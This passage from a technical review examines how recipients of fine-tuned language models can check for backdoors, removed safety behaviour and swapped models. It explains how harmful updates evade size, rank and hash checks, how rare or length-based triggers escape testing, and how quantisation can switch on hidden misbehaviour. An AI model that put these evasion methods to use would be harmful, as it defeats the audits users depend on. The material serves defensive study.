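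The evidence for this is thin. For backdoors, the paper cites *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), which covers only phrase triggers in fairly small models that judge the sentiment of a text. For safety removal, it cites *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* by Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), whose results suggest the opposite. They found that safety training makes only minimal changes to the weights, mainly so that a layer's output largely cancels out when the input is unsafe. A small change may therefore well be enough to remove refusal.

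The experiments by Shang and colleagues show that their cryptographic proofs catch updates that exceed a stated limit. Whether harmful updates tend to exceed that limit is a separate question, and the main text of the later version of their paper does not repeat the comparison between honest and harmful updates.

On each of the three measures, some harmful updates are smaller than ordinary honest ones:

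| Measure | Harmful update | Honest update |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 2.15–2.79% in the matrix that Shi and colleagues measured | 1–13% for the instruction-trained models that Altaf compared |
| Rank | 1 per matrix, before rounding, in the same edit | Nearly full after reinforcement learning, in Mukherjee and colleagues' tests |
| Weights changed | 0.02% in one of Wang and colleagues' backdoor edits | Over 99.99% in their benign full fine-tuning |

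These cases show that an attacker can choose a small harmful update. They don't show how often harmful updates are small, and nobody has a representative sample of real attacks. The 320-billion-weight test supports one part of the original claim, since that edit worked well only when it changed many matrices at once. But ordinary fine-tuning also changes many matrices, so a widespread update is not suspicious in itself.

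Updates of the same shape can be helpful or harmful. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) used a rank-one edit to strengthen refusal instead of removing it. One six-billion-weight model went from refusing 81.3% of harmful requests to refusing 99.5%, while the share of harmless requests it answered fell by less than two percentage points. Differences unrelated to safety can also be low-rank. Nakamura found that the difference between English and French text takes up only a few directions in the models tested.

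In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether a recipient could recognise a harmful update by its direction rather than its size. They took the directions in which safety training had most changed the weights of five Llama and Qwen models, then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. Both kinds of update lay along these directions to the same extent. Keeping only the part of an update that lay along them preserved more of its effect than keeping a random part of equal size, both for improving mathematics and for increasing harmful answers.

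Ponkshe and colleagues then trained on a data mixture that was 20% harmful and removed the part of the update that lay along the same directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical ability. They conclude that restricting these directions limits the size of a behavioural change rather than "its ethical nature".

This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding that some weights matter for refusal and little else. Damaging those weights is only one way to remove refusal, and their freezing experiment showed that fine-tuning can remove it by other means.

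Therefore, neither a cryptographic proof that an update stayed within a limit nor a legal threshold based on the amount of change can show that the model still refuses harmful requests.

### Harmless training can also remove safety

A recipient who finds that a fine-tuned model has stopped refusing harmful requests still doesn't know whether the fine-tuner intended it. Llama 2 Chat answered 94% of harmful requests after being fine-tuned on ordinary, non-malicious instructions.

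Carefully selecting the training data reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, a study from September 2026, the models answered none of the harmful test requests before fine-tuning and more than half after full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. They answered fewer when the 100 examples were those whose gradients conflicted least with safety training than when the examples were chosen at random, but they still answered over 52%.

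The effect also occurs in models that take spoken input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning three such models on selected harmless recordings raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from under 10% to as much as 87%.

A dishonest fine-tuner can weaken a model's safety behaviour by training it on carefully chosen harmless examples. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that selected harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in the model's internal representations, and found that training on them weakened safety. An auditor could read every example in such a training set and find nothing wrong. The fine-tuner could also truthfully say that the data was harmless and that safety loss is a known side effect.

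A fine-tuned model's behaviour may not reveal whether its training data was harmful. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on code with security flaws, and separately on the same code presented as teaching material. Earlier research had found that the first kind of training makes models give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as recommending crimes, while the second mostly does not. In Nadaf's test, the original model gave no such answers, the models trained on plain insecure code gave them 1.8–5.2% of the time, and the models trained on the teaching version 4.5–8.0%. A recipient who saw only those answers could not have told which models had the innocent training data. Nadaf found a small, consistent difference in the first training step, but calculating it requires the training data, which an untrusted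 fine-tuner controls.

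## How can a large replacement be passed off as a small update?

A wholesale replacement is usually easy to detect by comparing the delivered weights with the base model's, but much harder to detect from outputs alone.

### Subtraction and hashing

A recipient with both sets of weights can subtract them one matrix at a time, which shows at once which matrices changed and by how much. If two matrices have the same norm, the relative size of their difference depends only on their cosine similarity c, which is 1 for identical matrices and close to 0 for unrelated ones:

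```
‖Δ‖ / ‖W0‖ = √(2 − 2c)
```

The difference between an unrelated matrix and the original is therefore √2 times the original's norm, or 141%. The instruction-trained models that Altaf measured differed from their bases by only 1–13%, so a wholesale swap is easy to detect. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes the case of Reflection-70B, which its promoters presented in September 2024 as a breakthrough fine-tune. Outsiders then compared its weights with those of other models and found that the weights did not support the claims.

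A fine-tuner can still make a partial replacement sound small by averaging over the whole model. Suppose a model has 200 matrices of equal size and norm, and the fine-tuner completely replaces one. This changes 0.5% of the weights, and the norm of the whole update is √(2/200), or 10%, of the model's norm. Both figures are true, and the second falls within the range of honest updates. A separate limit for each matrix would expose the replacement.

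Subtraction also requires a genuine W0. A fine-tuner who supplies both files could send a false "base" that already contains most of the changes. The recipient can rule this out by checking that the hash of their W0 matches the one published by the base model's provider. A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and different files almost certainly have different hashes.

A hash can show that a model's weights changed but not by how much, since altering one weight and replacing all of them both produce a different hash. Shang and colleagues likewise note that a hash check cannot distinguish a rank-8 LoRA update from an arbitrary modification. If the fine-tuner keeps the new weights secret, the recipient cannot subtract the original weights from them to measure the change, and needs other evidence, such as a cryptographic proof about the hidden weights or an audit of the training run.

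### Rounding can turn rank 8 into nearly full rank

Many model files store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. For weights around 0.02, neighbouring storable values are about 0.00012 apart. When an honest fine-tuner merges a rank-8 adapter into such a model, the software adds the adapter's update BA to the original weights W0 and rounds every entry to the nearest storable value. Subtracting W0 then gives BA plus millions of small rounding errors.

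A small example shows what this does to the rank. Suppose W0 contains only whole numbers and the file format can store nothing else:

```
BA =  0.4  0.7  1.3     stored Δ =  0  1  1
      0.8  1.4  2.6                 1  1  3
      1.6  2.8  5.2                 2  3  5
```

BA is the column (1, 2, 4) times the row (0.4, 0.7, 1.3), so its rank is 1. The stored Δ has rank 3, the maximum for a 3 × 3 matrix, because its rows are no longer exactly proportional after rounding. In a 4096 × 4096 matrix, rounding can raise the rank from 8 to nearly 4,096, so a recipient who enforced a strict rank limit of 8 would reject honest updates.

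The adapter's structure is usually still visible. Any matrix is a sum of perpendicular rank-one pieces. The size of each piece is called its singular value, and the matrix's rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Suppose the weights are around 0.02 and the adapter changes them by about 1%. If the adapter's eight pieces are equally large, each has a singular value of about 0.29, while the largest piece of the rounding error has one of about 0.0045. The recipient would see eight large singular values and many others at least 60 times smaller.

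Counting only the large singular values gives an "effective rank". Shang and colleagues measured an effective rank of exactly 8 in the attention matrices of a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned with LoRA. They left mixed-precision updates to future work. A recipient who uses this measure has to choose a cut-off, and any change below it goes unchecked.

### Reordering hidden units changes the weights but not the function

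Inside each layer, hidden units calculate numbers from the layer's input and pass them on. Each unit has a row of incoming weights in one matrix, U, and a column of outgoing weights in the next, D. The order of the units is arbitrary, so swapping two rows of U and the matching columns of D leaves the output unchanged:

```
Original     U = 2  1    D = 5  4    input (1, 2) → units (4, 6)
                 0  3                output 5×4 + 4×6 = 44

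Reordered    U = 0  3    D = 4  5    input (1, 2) → units (6, 4)
                 2  1                output 4×6 + 5×4 = 44
```

All six weights differ, and the change to U has a larger norm than U itself, yet the two versions give the same output for every input. Llama-type layers have two incoming matrices, so to keep the output unchanged, the same reordering must apply to the rows of both and to the columns of the outgoing matrix (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025, *Independence Tests for Language Models*).

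Thoroughly reordering the rows of a large matrix changes it by about 141% if the rows are unrelated, the same as swapping in an unrelated model. Ordinary training doesn't reorder units, but file conversion can do something similar. Bin Adil and Aamir found that the converter for GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, reorders rows in the attention matrices of Llama-family models. Someone may also reorder a model's weights deliberately to hide its origin. *FNF* (2026) notes that reordering and rescaling weights can defeat direct weight comparison without affecting the outputs.

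A recipient who suspects that units were reordered can match each one to the most similar unit in the base model and undo the reordering. The remaining difference between the two models will be small if the fine-tuner made only a small update, but still large if the model is an unrelated replacement.

### Small by one measure, large by another

The table applies these calculations to a 4096 × 4096 matrix with weights around 0.02. The figures are approximate.

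| Update | Relative norm | Rank | Weights changed | Effect on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one row with unrelated numbers | 2% | 1 | 0.02% | Depends on the row |
| Merge a rank-8 adapter and round | 1% | Nearly 4,096 | 76% | What the adapter was trained to do |
| Add 0.02 to every weight | 100% | 1 | 100% | Shifts all the matrix's outputs equally |
| Reorder hidden units, with matching changes in the other matrices | 141% | Nearly 4,096 | Nearly 100% | None |
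| Swap in an unrelated model | 141% | 4,096 | Nearly 100% | A different model's behaviour |

A large difference therefore does not prove that the fine-tuner replaced the model, since reordering gives almost the same figures as replacement and changes nothing a user could notice. An update that produces only a small difference can still be harmful, as the single-neuron backdoor showed.

Quantisation, which stores weights in fewer bits to save memory, makes small differences even harder to interpret. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a four-bit version of Mistral 7B with the original and found a cosine similarity of 0.998. By the formula above, that is a difference of about 6%. The edit that removed most refusals from GLM-5.3-Flash changed the one matrix measured by less than half as much. A recipient who accepts a 6% difference as the result of quantisation could therefore be accepting a harmful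 edit as well.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

When subtraction gives a large or confusing result, the recipient can check whether the delivered model came from the agreed base. Zhu and colleagues test this by shuffling the hidden units of one model many times. If the original pair of models is much more similar than the shuffled pairs, the two models probably share an origin. They tested all 210 pairs among 21 models of the same design, and their main tests correctly identified all 69 related pairs. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was related to Meta's Llama 2 70B.

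This test fails if someone reorders the units after fine-tuning. A more robust version matches the two models' units twice, once with each of the two incoming matrices. If the models are related, the two matchings agree even after reordering, because reordering the units rearranges both matrices in the same way. It also still worked after individual layers were retrained from scratch. It gives no exact error guarantee, but on the 141 unrelated pairs it behaved as a valid statistical test should.

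*modelDNA* reads only 100–300 MB of a typical seven-billion-weight model. It identified the correct parent for all 13 models in its main test and raised no false alarms among 107 unrelated pairs. It cannot distinguish a copy quantised to four bits or fewer from a lightly fine-tuned one, though it can still identify the parent. Reordering defeats three of its four types of evidence.

Showing that one model descends from another is much weaker than showing that it differs by only a small update. One of the models that Zhu and colleagues correctly traced to Llama 2 had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. A fine-tuner could therefore change a model's behaviour drastically and still pass a descent test.

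A model can also be replaced by one that behaves like it but shares none of its weights. This happens in distillation, where a developer trains a separate model to imitate another's outputs. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports lineage scores of at least 0.996 for GPT-2 models after quantisation or LoRA, and at least 0.855 after fine-tuning or pruning, but only about 0.002 for distilled models. If a recipient ordered an update to a particular base model, a distilled model is a replacement, however similar its answers.

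### Testing descent from outputs alone

A recipient without access to the weights can look for signs in the outputs that one model was derived from another. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give the suspect model and its supposed parent thousands of short prompts whose next token is hard to guess, and count how often the two models agree. They also count how often the suspect agrees with control models, which are not its ancestors. They conclude that the suspect descends from the supposed parent only if it agrees with that model significantly more often than with any control.

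On two collections totalling over 600 models, a test using 3,000 prompts per model found 80–90% of the true parent–child pairs, and 90–95% of the pairs it reported were correct. Choosing prompts on which the candidate parents and controls disagreed cut the number needed to 500. More prompts did not always help, because a more sensitive test also picks up similarities between models that only had similar training. With only four random controls, over 90% of the reported pairs in the more varied collection were wrong.

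The largest model in these tests had four billion weights, and Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody has tried to disguise the outputs. An exact test exists, but it requires the original model's training data and either a large amount of text from the suspect model or retraining several models, according to *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025).

### Which model is behind the service?

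Behavioural tests cannot confirm that a hosted service is running the agreed version of a model, as Jin and colleagues point out.

Some services appear to misdescribe their models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers and tested eight models at each of three services. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers resembled those of a different model. Two services selling GPT-5 gave answers that most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. Such a match suggests substitution but doesn't prove it or show whether the operator intended to deceive.

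Ordinary tests could easily miss such a swap. One service's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled the open model Qwen2.5-7B, which scores within two percentage points of the real GPT-4o-mini on difficult science questions but does much worse on competition mathematics. Conversely, all three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the correct model but answered about 37% of medical questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official service.

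Zhang and colleagues estimated error rates by setting up six services whose true models they knew. Their fingerprinting method, which compares answers to selected questions with a database, wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. Model equality testing, which checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model, wrongly flagged honest services 4.67% of the time and missed 18.67% of substitutions.

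Quantised substitutes are harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its eight-bit versions, but the classifiers were right only around 50% of the time, no better than guessing. For smaller models, equality testing detected quantisation less than 20% of the time, even when the quantised model answered every request. Asking the model to identify itself helped little, because the answers rarely included its size or precision and a hidden instruction could make it claim another name.

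A service can also use the cheaper model for only some requests. Honest services complicate detection because they use different sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address this by running the claimed model themselves and measuring how surprising each returned answer is under it:

```
score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation
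```

They first choose the temperature that brings the scores for the whole batch as close to zero on average as possible, then count the answers that still score above 3. A few are normal, so the threshold for suspicion is between five and eight out of 200. Across 26 ordinary honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. These are the detection rates for services claiming to run Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 requests and answers of up to 400 tokens:

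| Model used for some of the requests | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Doubling the number of requests did not improve the result in the last row. On short answers, the test also almost never flagged services that used four-bit weights. It flagged one service that adds its own hidden instructions in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. An alarm therefore does not always mean the service has swapped the model.

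This method needs the weights of the claimed model, which a customer of a privately fine-tuned, hosted model does not have. Such a customer could instead record the model's answers during acceptance testing and compare them with later ones. *KBF* (2026) similarly compares services with recorded reference answers. Of all possible substitutions between 16 models, it missed only 13, all upgrades. However, such a comparison can show only that the model has changed since the recording, not that the original was the one agreed. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a service may pass during one period and use a different model later.

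## Why can a compromised model pass validation?

A recipient who has confirmed that the delivered model descends from the agreed base still has to find out how it behaves. Validation estimates the model's failure rate on inputs like those in the test.

### What zero failures can prove

Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs and the recipient draws n of them independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result:

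```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05     so     p ≈ 3/n
```

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the recipient can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, a service answering a million requests a day would fail on about 300 of them.

Public safety suites are much smaller than 10,000 prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated what they can establish. The table extends those figures to a commoner and a much rarer failure, using the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used suite, as the example:

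| True failure rate | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Chance that 520 tests show none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Almost zero |
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| One in ten million | About 30 million | 99.995% |

These numbers hold only if the prompts are independent, but test writers often produce many variants of one template, and a model tends to pass or fail them together. If 10,000 prompts come in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, the standard correction divides the prompt count by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. This leaves the equivalent of about 2,900 independent prompts, and the bound rises from 0.03% to roughly 0.1%.

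Adding more prompts of the same kind cannot fix a mismatch between the tests and real use. Kaur points out that a model could fail on a type of input that makes up a negligible share of the tests but nearly all of what users send. Kaur compared the prompts in two public suites with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the queries. The test prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but there is no large public collection of such attacks to compare them with.

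In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) partly address the problem of scale. They measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even if it usually didn't, and extrapolated from the highest of these probabilities. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. However, the method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. A backdoored model's answers to ordinary prompts show no such trend, because the hidden behaviour depends on a condition those prompts don't meet.

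### How often a test contains the trigger

Suppose a trigger occurs in one of every ten million ordinary prompts and always works. Then

```
chance that 10,000 tests include it = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.1%
tests needed for a 95% chance       ≈ 3 × 10,000,000 = 30 million
```

If the backdoor works on only half of triggered inputs, the recipient needs 60 million tests to see it. They also have to recognise the bad answer. In the main experiment of *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), the trigger makes a model write code that sends its web requests to the wrong address. A reviewer looking for offensive or dangerous text would see nothing wrong with the code.

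A secret phrase can appear in far fewer than one in ten million prompts. Gemma 3 270M, the model in Bulut's experiment, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, which allows 262,144³, or about 18 quadrillion, three-token sequences. If prompts were random text, a particular sequence would appear about once every 50 years on a service that receives a billion 1,000-token prompts a day. Real text isn't random, so common phrases appear much more often, but a meaningless combination may never appear until the attacker, who needs only one prompt, uses it.

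A backdoor is more likely to be set off by accident if it also responds to inputs close to its trigger, but not all backdoors do. For certain specially constructed models, cryptographers have proved that no feasible amount of black-box testing will find the backdoor.

Other triggers are common in real use but rarely appear in tests. In a proof of concept by Wen and colleagues, the backdoor activates once a conversation passes a set length, and the model can then issue a command that emails the chat history to an attacker. A test suite of short, separate questions would never reach that length, however many questions it contained, but a few long conversations would.

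### Accuracy tests that never call for a refusal

A hospital that orders a model for summarising medical notes will test it on medical notes. If none of the test inputs gives the model a reason to refuse, the score will be the same whether or not the model can still refuse.

*SafeGene* (2026) measured task accuracy and safety in models from five families, each fine-tuned for four tasks. The fine-tuned models averaged 90.06% accuracy on their tasks, but the average share of harmful requests that succeeded across three safety benchmarks rose from 32.21% before fine-tuning to 39.91% after. A recipient who checked only task accuracy would not have detected the increase.

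### One language, one turn, familiar prompts

A recipient who does test for refusals may test in only one language. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained six small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on 1,000 harmless examples in each of nine languages. They then gave the models 440 harmful requests in English and in the language used for fine-tuning. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many of the Portuguese requests as before. But the versions of Gemma-3-4B fine-tuned in languages other than English generally complied with fewer of the English requests, so an English-only test would usually have suggested that fine-tuning had made the model safer.

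The effect differed between models. Llama-3.2-3B complied with more English requests after training in any of nine languages, but tests in the training language showed an increase for only four of them. General-knowledge scores didn't reliably predict compliance either, because compliance rose as scores rose in some models and as scores fell in others.

The language gap can exist before any fine-tuning. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English, but 35 of its 375 answers (9.3%) were unsafe when the same prompts were in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. By the 3/n rule, the English result puts the failure rate below 4%, which is too low for the other five languages combined.

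Tests that use single questions also miss failures that develop over a conversation. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,345 Japanese conversations about medical ethics, each with three turns that gradually became more harmful. Two other language models scored every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Part of this drop must come from the requests themselves, since a conversation could open with a harmless question. But the models differed widely. Two Claude models stayed above 9 throughout, while three models specialised for medicine were below 4 by the third turn.

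Many recipients test models with published prompts, which a fine-tuner can also download and train on. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) shows how large the effect of familiarity might be, although it tested separate safety filters rather than chat models. It compared the filters' accuracy on 1,300 public prompts with their accuracy on 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91% to 34%, while the most consistent filter lost only 6.3 percentage points. The public prompts may have been in Qwen3Guard's training data, but the new prompts may also have been harder for it.

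Small changes in a safety score are hard to interpret even with good prompts. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different scores. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that the apparent effect of fine-tuning can depend on the choice of benchmark and automated judge. The judges were unreliable when a fine-tuned model gave incoherent answers.

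### A safety report inherited from the base model

A fine-tuner can attach the base model's safety report to the delivered model without stating anything false, even though the report describes the base weights, W0, and the recipient will run the fine-tuned weights, W*.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared public fine-tunes of several models with their bases, using 15 benchmarks and 12,538 prompts in total. Seven fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored on average 3.1 points lower than the original on safety. The paper reports an average loss of 4.9 points, but that figure includes a model without instruction training. The changes ranged from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2. On resistance to helping with cyberattacks, one version lost 29.9 points and another gained 16.2.

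Fine-tuning a model for a sensitive field doesn't reliably make it more careful. On the Japanese medical conversations, a medical version of Qwen3-8B scored 4.50, compared with 5.60 for the original, and a medical version of Qwen3-32B scored 4.85, compared with 6.40. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. One family of medical models improved on its base model, but three other families did worse than theirs.

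Recipients often have no separate report to consult. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Almost all had a model card, the page that describes a model, and 75.2% had fields about safety. Many of those fields contained only general warnings, with no description of what was tested. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) found an entry for a safety risk assessment for only 9.76% of about 97,900 models on the same site.

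### Changes after the test

Even a thorough test applies only to the version the recipient tested. Many people download a full-precision model and then quantise it, or use a copy that a volunteer has quantised. Quantisation changes nearly every weight slightly, and a fine-tuner can plan for this.

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, modified three models so that they behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved after conversion to GGUF. They tested nine GGUF variants. The converted and unconverted models differed by 88.7 percentage points on writing insecure code, 85.0 on inserting content of the attacker's choice and 30.1 on refusing harmless requests. Because the conversion itself triggers the behaviour, no prompt would have exposed it in the original file, and the attack works even if the person converting the model is honest.

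A recipient can make sure the model they validate is the one they deploy by testing the exact file they will use, at the same precision, and recording its hash to detect later changes. With a hosted service, the recipient has no file to hash, so they can't detect changes this way.

### What validation does catch

Validation easily finds failures that occur often. Suppose the base model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the delivered model refuses 40%, roughly the loss that Shi and colleagues produced in GLM-5.3-Flash. On 20 such requests, the recipient would expect 19 refusals and see about eight. The damaged model would have less than a 0.2% chance of refusing 15 or more. Validation also catches backdoors that damage ordinary performance, as one did in the larger bug-fixing agent.

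An average over many benchmarks can still hide a loss of refusal. One of the Llama versions that Han and Takahashi tested was "abliterated", meaning that someone had edited out its refusals. Its overall safety score fell by only 1.9 points, less than the 3.1-point drop for a programming version. A recipient should therefore check the results for plain harmful requests separately, and read the model's answers as well as the score.

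As Kaur argues against critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether, clean results from modest test suites can be strong evidence about common failures. A model that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to get through 520 prompts without a failure as one that fails 1% of the time. For models that fail 0.05% and 0.1% of the time, the ratio is only 1.3, so a clean run does little to distinguish them.

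Validation is also the only direct evidence of what a model does. Altaf's comparison with random noise showed that the size of the update is no substitute for validation.

Tests that the recipient writes and keeps secret are more useful than public ones. A fine-tuner who knows the prompts can train the model to pass them, but one who knows only the subject has to make the model behave well across the whole subject, which is close to doing the job properly. Secrecy does not help against a trigger, though. *BadNets* also used a private test set, and its backdoored models still passed. If the fine-tuner hosts the model, the prompts stop being secret the first time the recipient sends them.

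The table shows what each kind of test can catch, assuming the recipient runs it on the version they will deploy:

| Test | Planted backdoor | Removed safety behaviour | Large replacement | Damage in chosen places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the agreed task | Only if it harms ordinary performance | No | Only if the substitute does worse | Only in the places tested |
| Public safety prompts, one language and one turn | Almost never | Large losses, unless the fine-tuner trained on the prompts | Only if the substitute refuses noticeably more or less | Only lost refusals in that language |
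| Secret safety prompts in the languages and conversation lengths of real use | Only if the trigger is common in such use | Large losses | Only if the substitute refuses noticeably more or less | Lost refusals in the languages and subjects tested |
| Secret tests of each high-stakes use, such as dosage instructions in every language | Only if the trigger is common in that use | Only if they include requests the model should refuse | Only if the substitute does worse there | Yes, if the damage is frequent enough to appear in the sample |

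## What can be found by comparing the model with its base?

Ordinary tests rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, but the weights that produce the hidden behaviour are always in the model file. A recipient who has both W0 and W* can look for those weights without knowing the trigger. The size of Δ indicates little about what an update does, so researchers have tried to interpret the contents of Δ. They have also compared the two models' internal computations and outputs on the same text.

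### From a weight difference to a list of words

The recipient first computes Δ for each matrix. A calculation called singular value decomposition then splits it into its perpendicular rank-one pieces, whose sizes are the singular values σ:

```
Δ = σ1 u1 v1ᵀ + σ2 u2 v2ᵀ + ...
```

Each piece works like the rank-one backdoor edits described earlier. It responds to the input pattern v and changes the output in the direction u. The pieces with the largest singular values are the update's main changes. The rank-one update from the earlier examples, the column (0, 1, 2) times the row (0, 1, 2), has a single piece, with σ = 5 and u ≈ (0, 0.45, 0.89).

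The last step turns u into words. A language model stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary. To choose the next token, it takes the dot product of its final internal vector with each stored vector, and a high result makes a token likely. The recipient can score u in the same way. With an invented vocabulary of three tokens, the result is:

```
token        stored vector     score
"the"        (3, 1,  0)        0.45
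"send"       (1, 2, −1)        0
"invalid"    (0, 1,  3)        3.13
```

This update mainly affects how the model writes "invalid". It could make the token more likely or less likely, because reversing the signs of both u and v leaves the piece unchanged.

Real models give much longer lists. For Gemma 3 270M, Bulut scored 2,304 directions against every token in the vocabulary. The main directions can also miss most of the change. In three fully fine-tuned versions of this model, the top 16 directions accounted for only 15–19% of the squared norm of one matrix's update in a typical layer.

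A recipient can compare u with the model's activations (the vectors that pass between layers as the model processes text) instead of translating u into words. If an activation lines up with u much more closely than usual, the text may have set off a behaviour that fine-tuning added.

### Clean fine-tunes as a yardstick

Honest fine-tuning also changes a model's response to some tokens much more than others, so a large change for one token is, by itself, weak evidence of a backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly fine-tuning had changed a small model's response to each token. Largely the same tokens stood out in two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base, with a correlation of 0.78, so much of such a ranking reflects the base model rather than the particular update.

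Khilar's solution is to train several clean fine-tunes of the same base and use them to work out what is normal for each token:

```
score = (change in suspect − average clean change) / standard deviation of clean changes
```

Suppose the raw change is 40 for one token and 12 for another. If clean fine-tunes average 39 for the first, with a standard deviation of 2, its adjusted score is 0.5. If they average 4 for the second, with a standard deviation of 1, its adjusted score is 8. The second token is more suspicious, although its raw change is smaller. Khilar tried both measures on three backdoored models, and the adjusted score identified the trigger in all three, while the raw change identified it in none.

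This method examines the matrices that take in a token's internal vector, so it searches for the trigger rather than the hidden behaviour. It runs the base model but never the suspect model. Khilar fixed the formula before creating new triggers, each a two-word phrase that made the model agree with a user's wrong answer. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, from two model families, the top-ranked token out of about 50,000 was part of the trigger.

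A defender can use even a single recovered token. In an earlier experiment with six backdoors, deleting the recovered token from users' prompts cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% without lowering clean accuracy.

The largest model in these tests had half a billion weights, and every model learned the same artificial task. The method also detects a trace left by training, not the parts that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the method still identified the trigger after the backdoor had stopped working.

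The baseline for comparison also has to suit the way the suspect model was trained. A simpler test, which uses the same score only to decide whether a model has a backdoor, wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had learned at a slower rate than the reference models. Rescaling each update to the typical size of a clean update removed both false alarms.

### Changes that the recipient asked for

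An unusual change may be one the recipient requested. For example, a company might ask for a coding model that uses its new web domain, and the resulting Δ could look much like the Δ from a backdoor that redirects web requests.

Bulut therefore gave the reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a short brief on what the update was supposed to change and a one-page summary of Δ, which a script had produced by comparing the update with clean fine-tunes. GPT-6 Astra had to decide whether the update did anything relevant to security that the brief didn't cover. In the summary of one backdoored model, a line showed that the update favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", the ending of the web addresses in the example tasks.

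| Updates reviewed from their weights | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 |
| The same, with the revealing lines removed from the summary | 0 of 47 |
| The same, with a brief that allowed the redirect | 1 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 |

The reviewer described the change correctly in all 40 cases. Much of this success came from the summary, since a simple rule-based script using the same summary also flagged 40 backdoored models, though it flagged 26 clean ones too. The more informative half of the summary was empty for the adapters, because they changed only attention matrices and that half covers a different part of the model.

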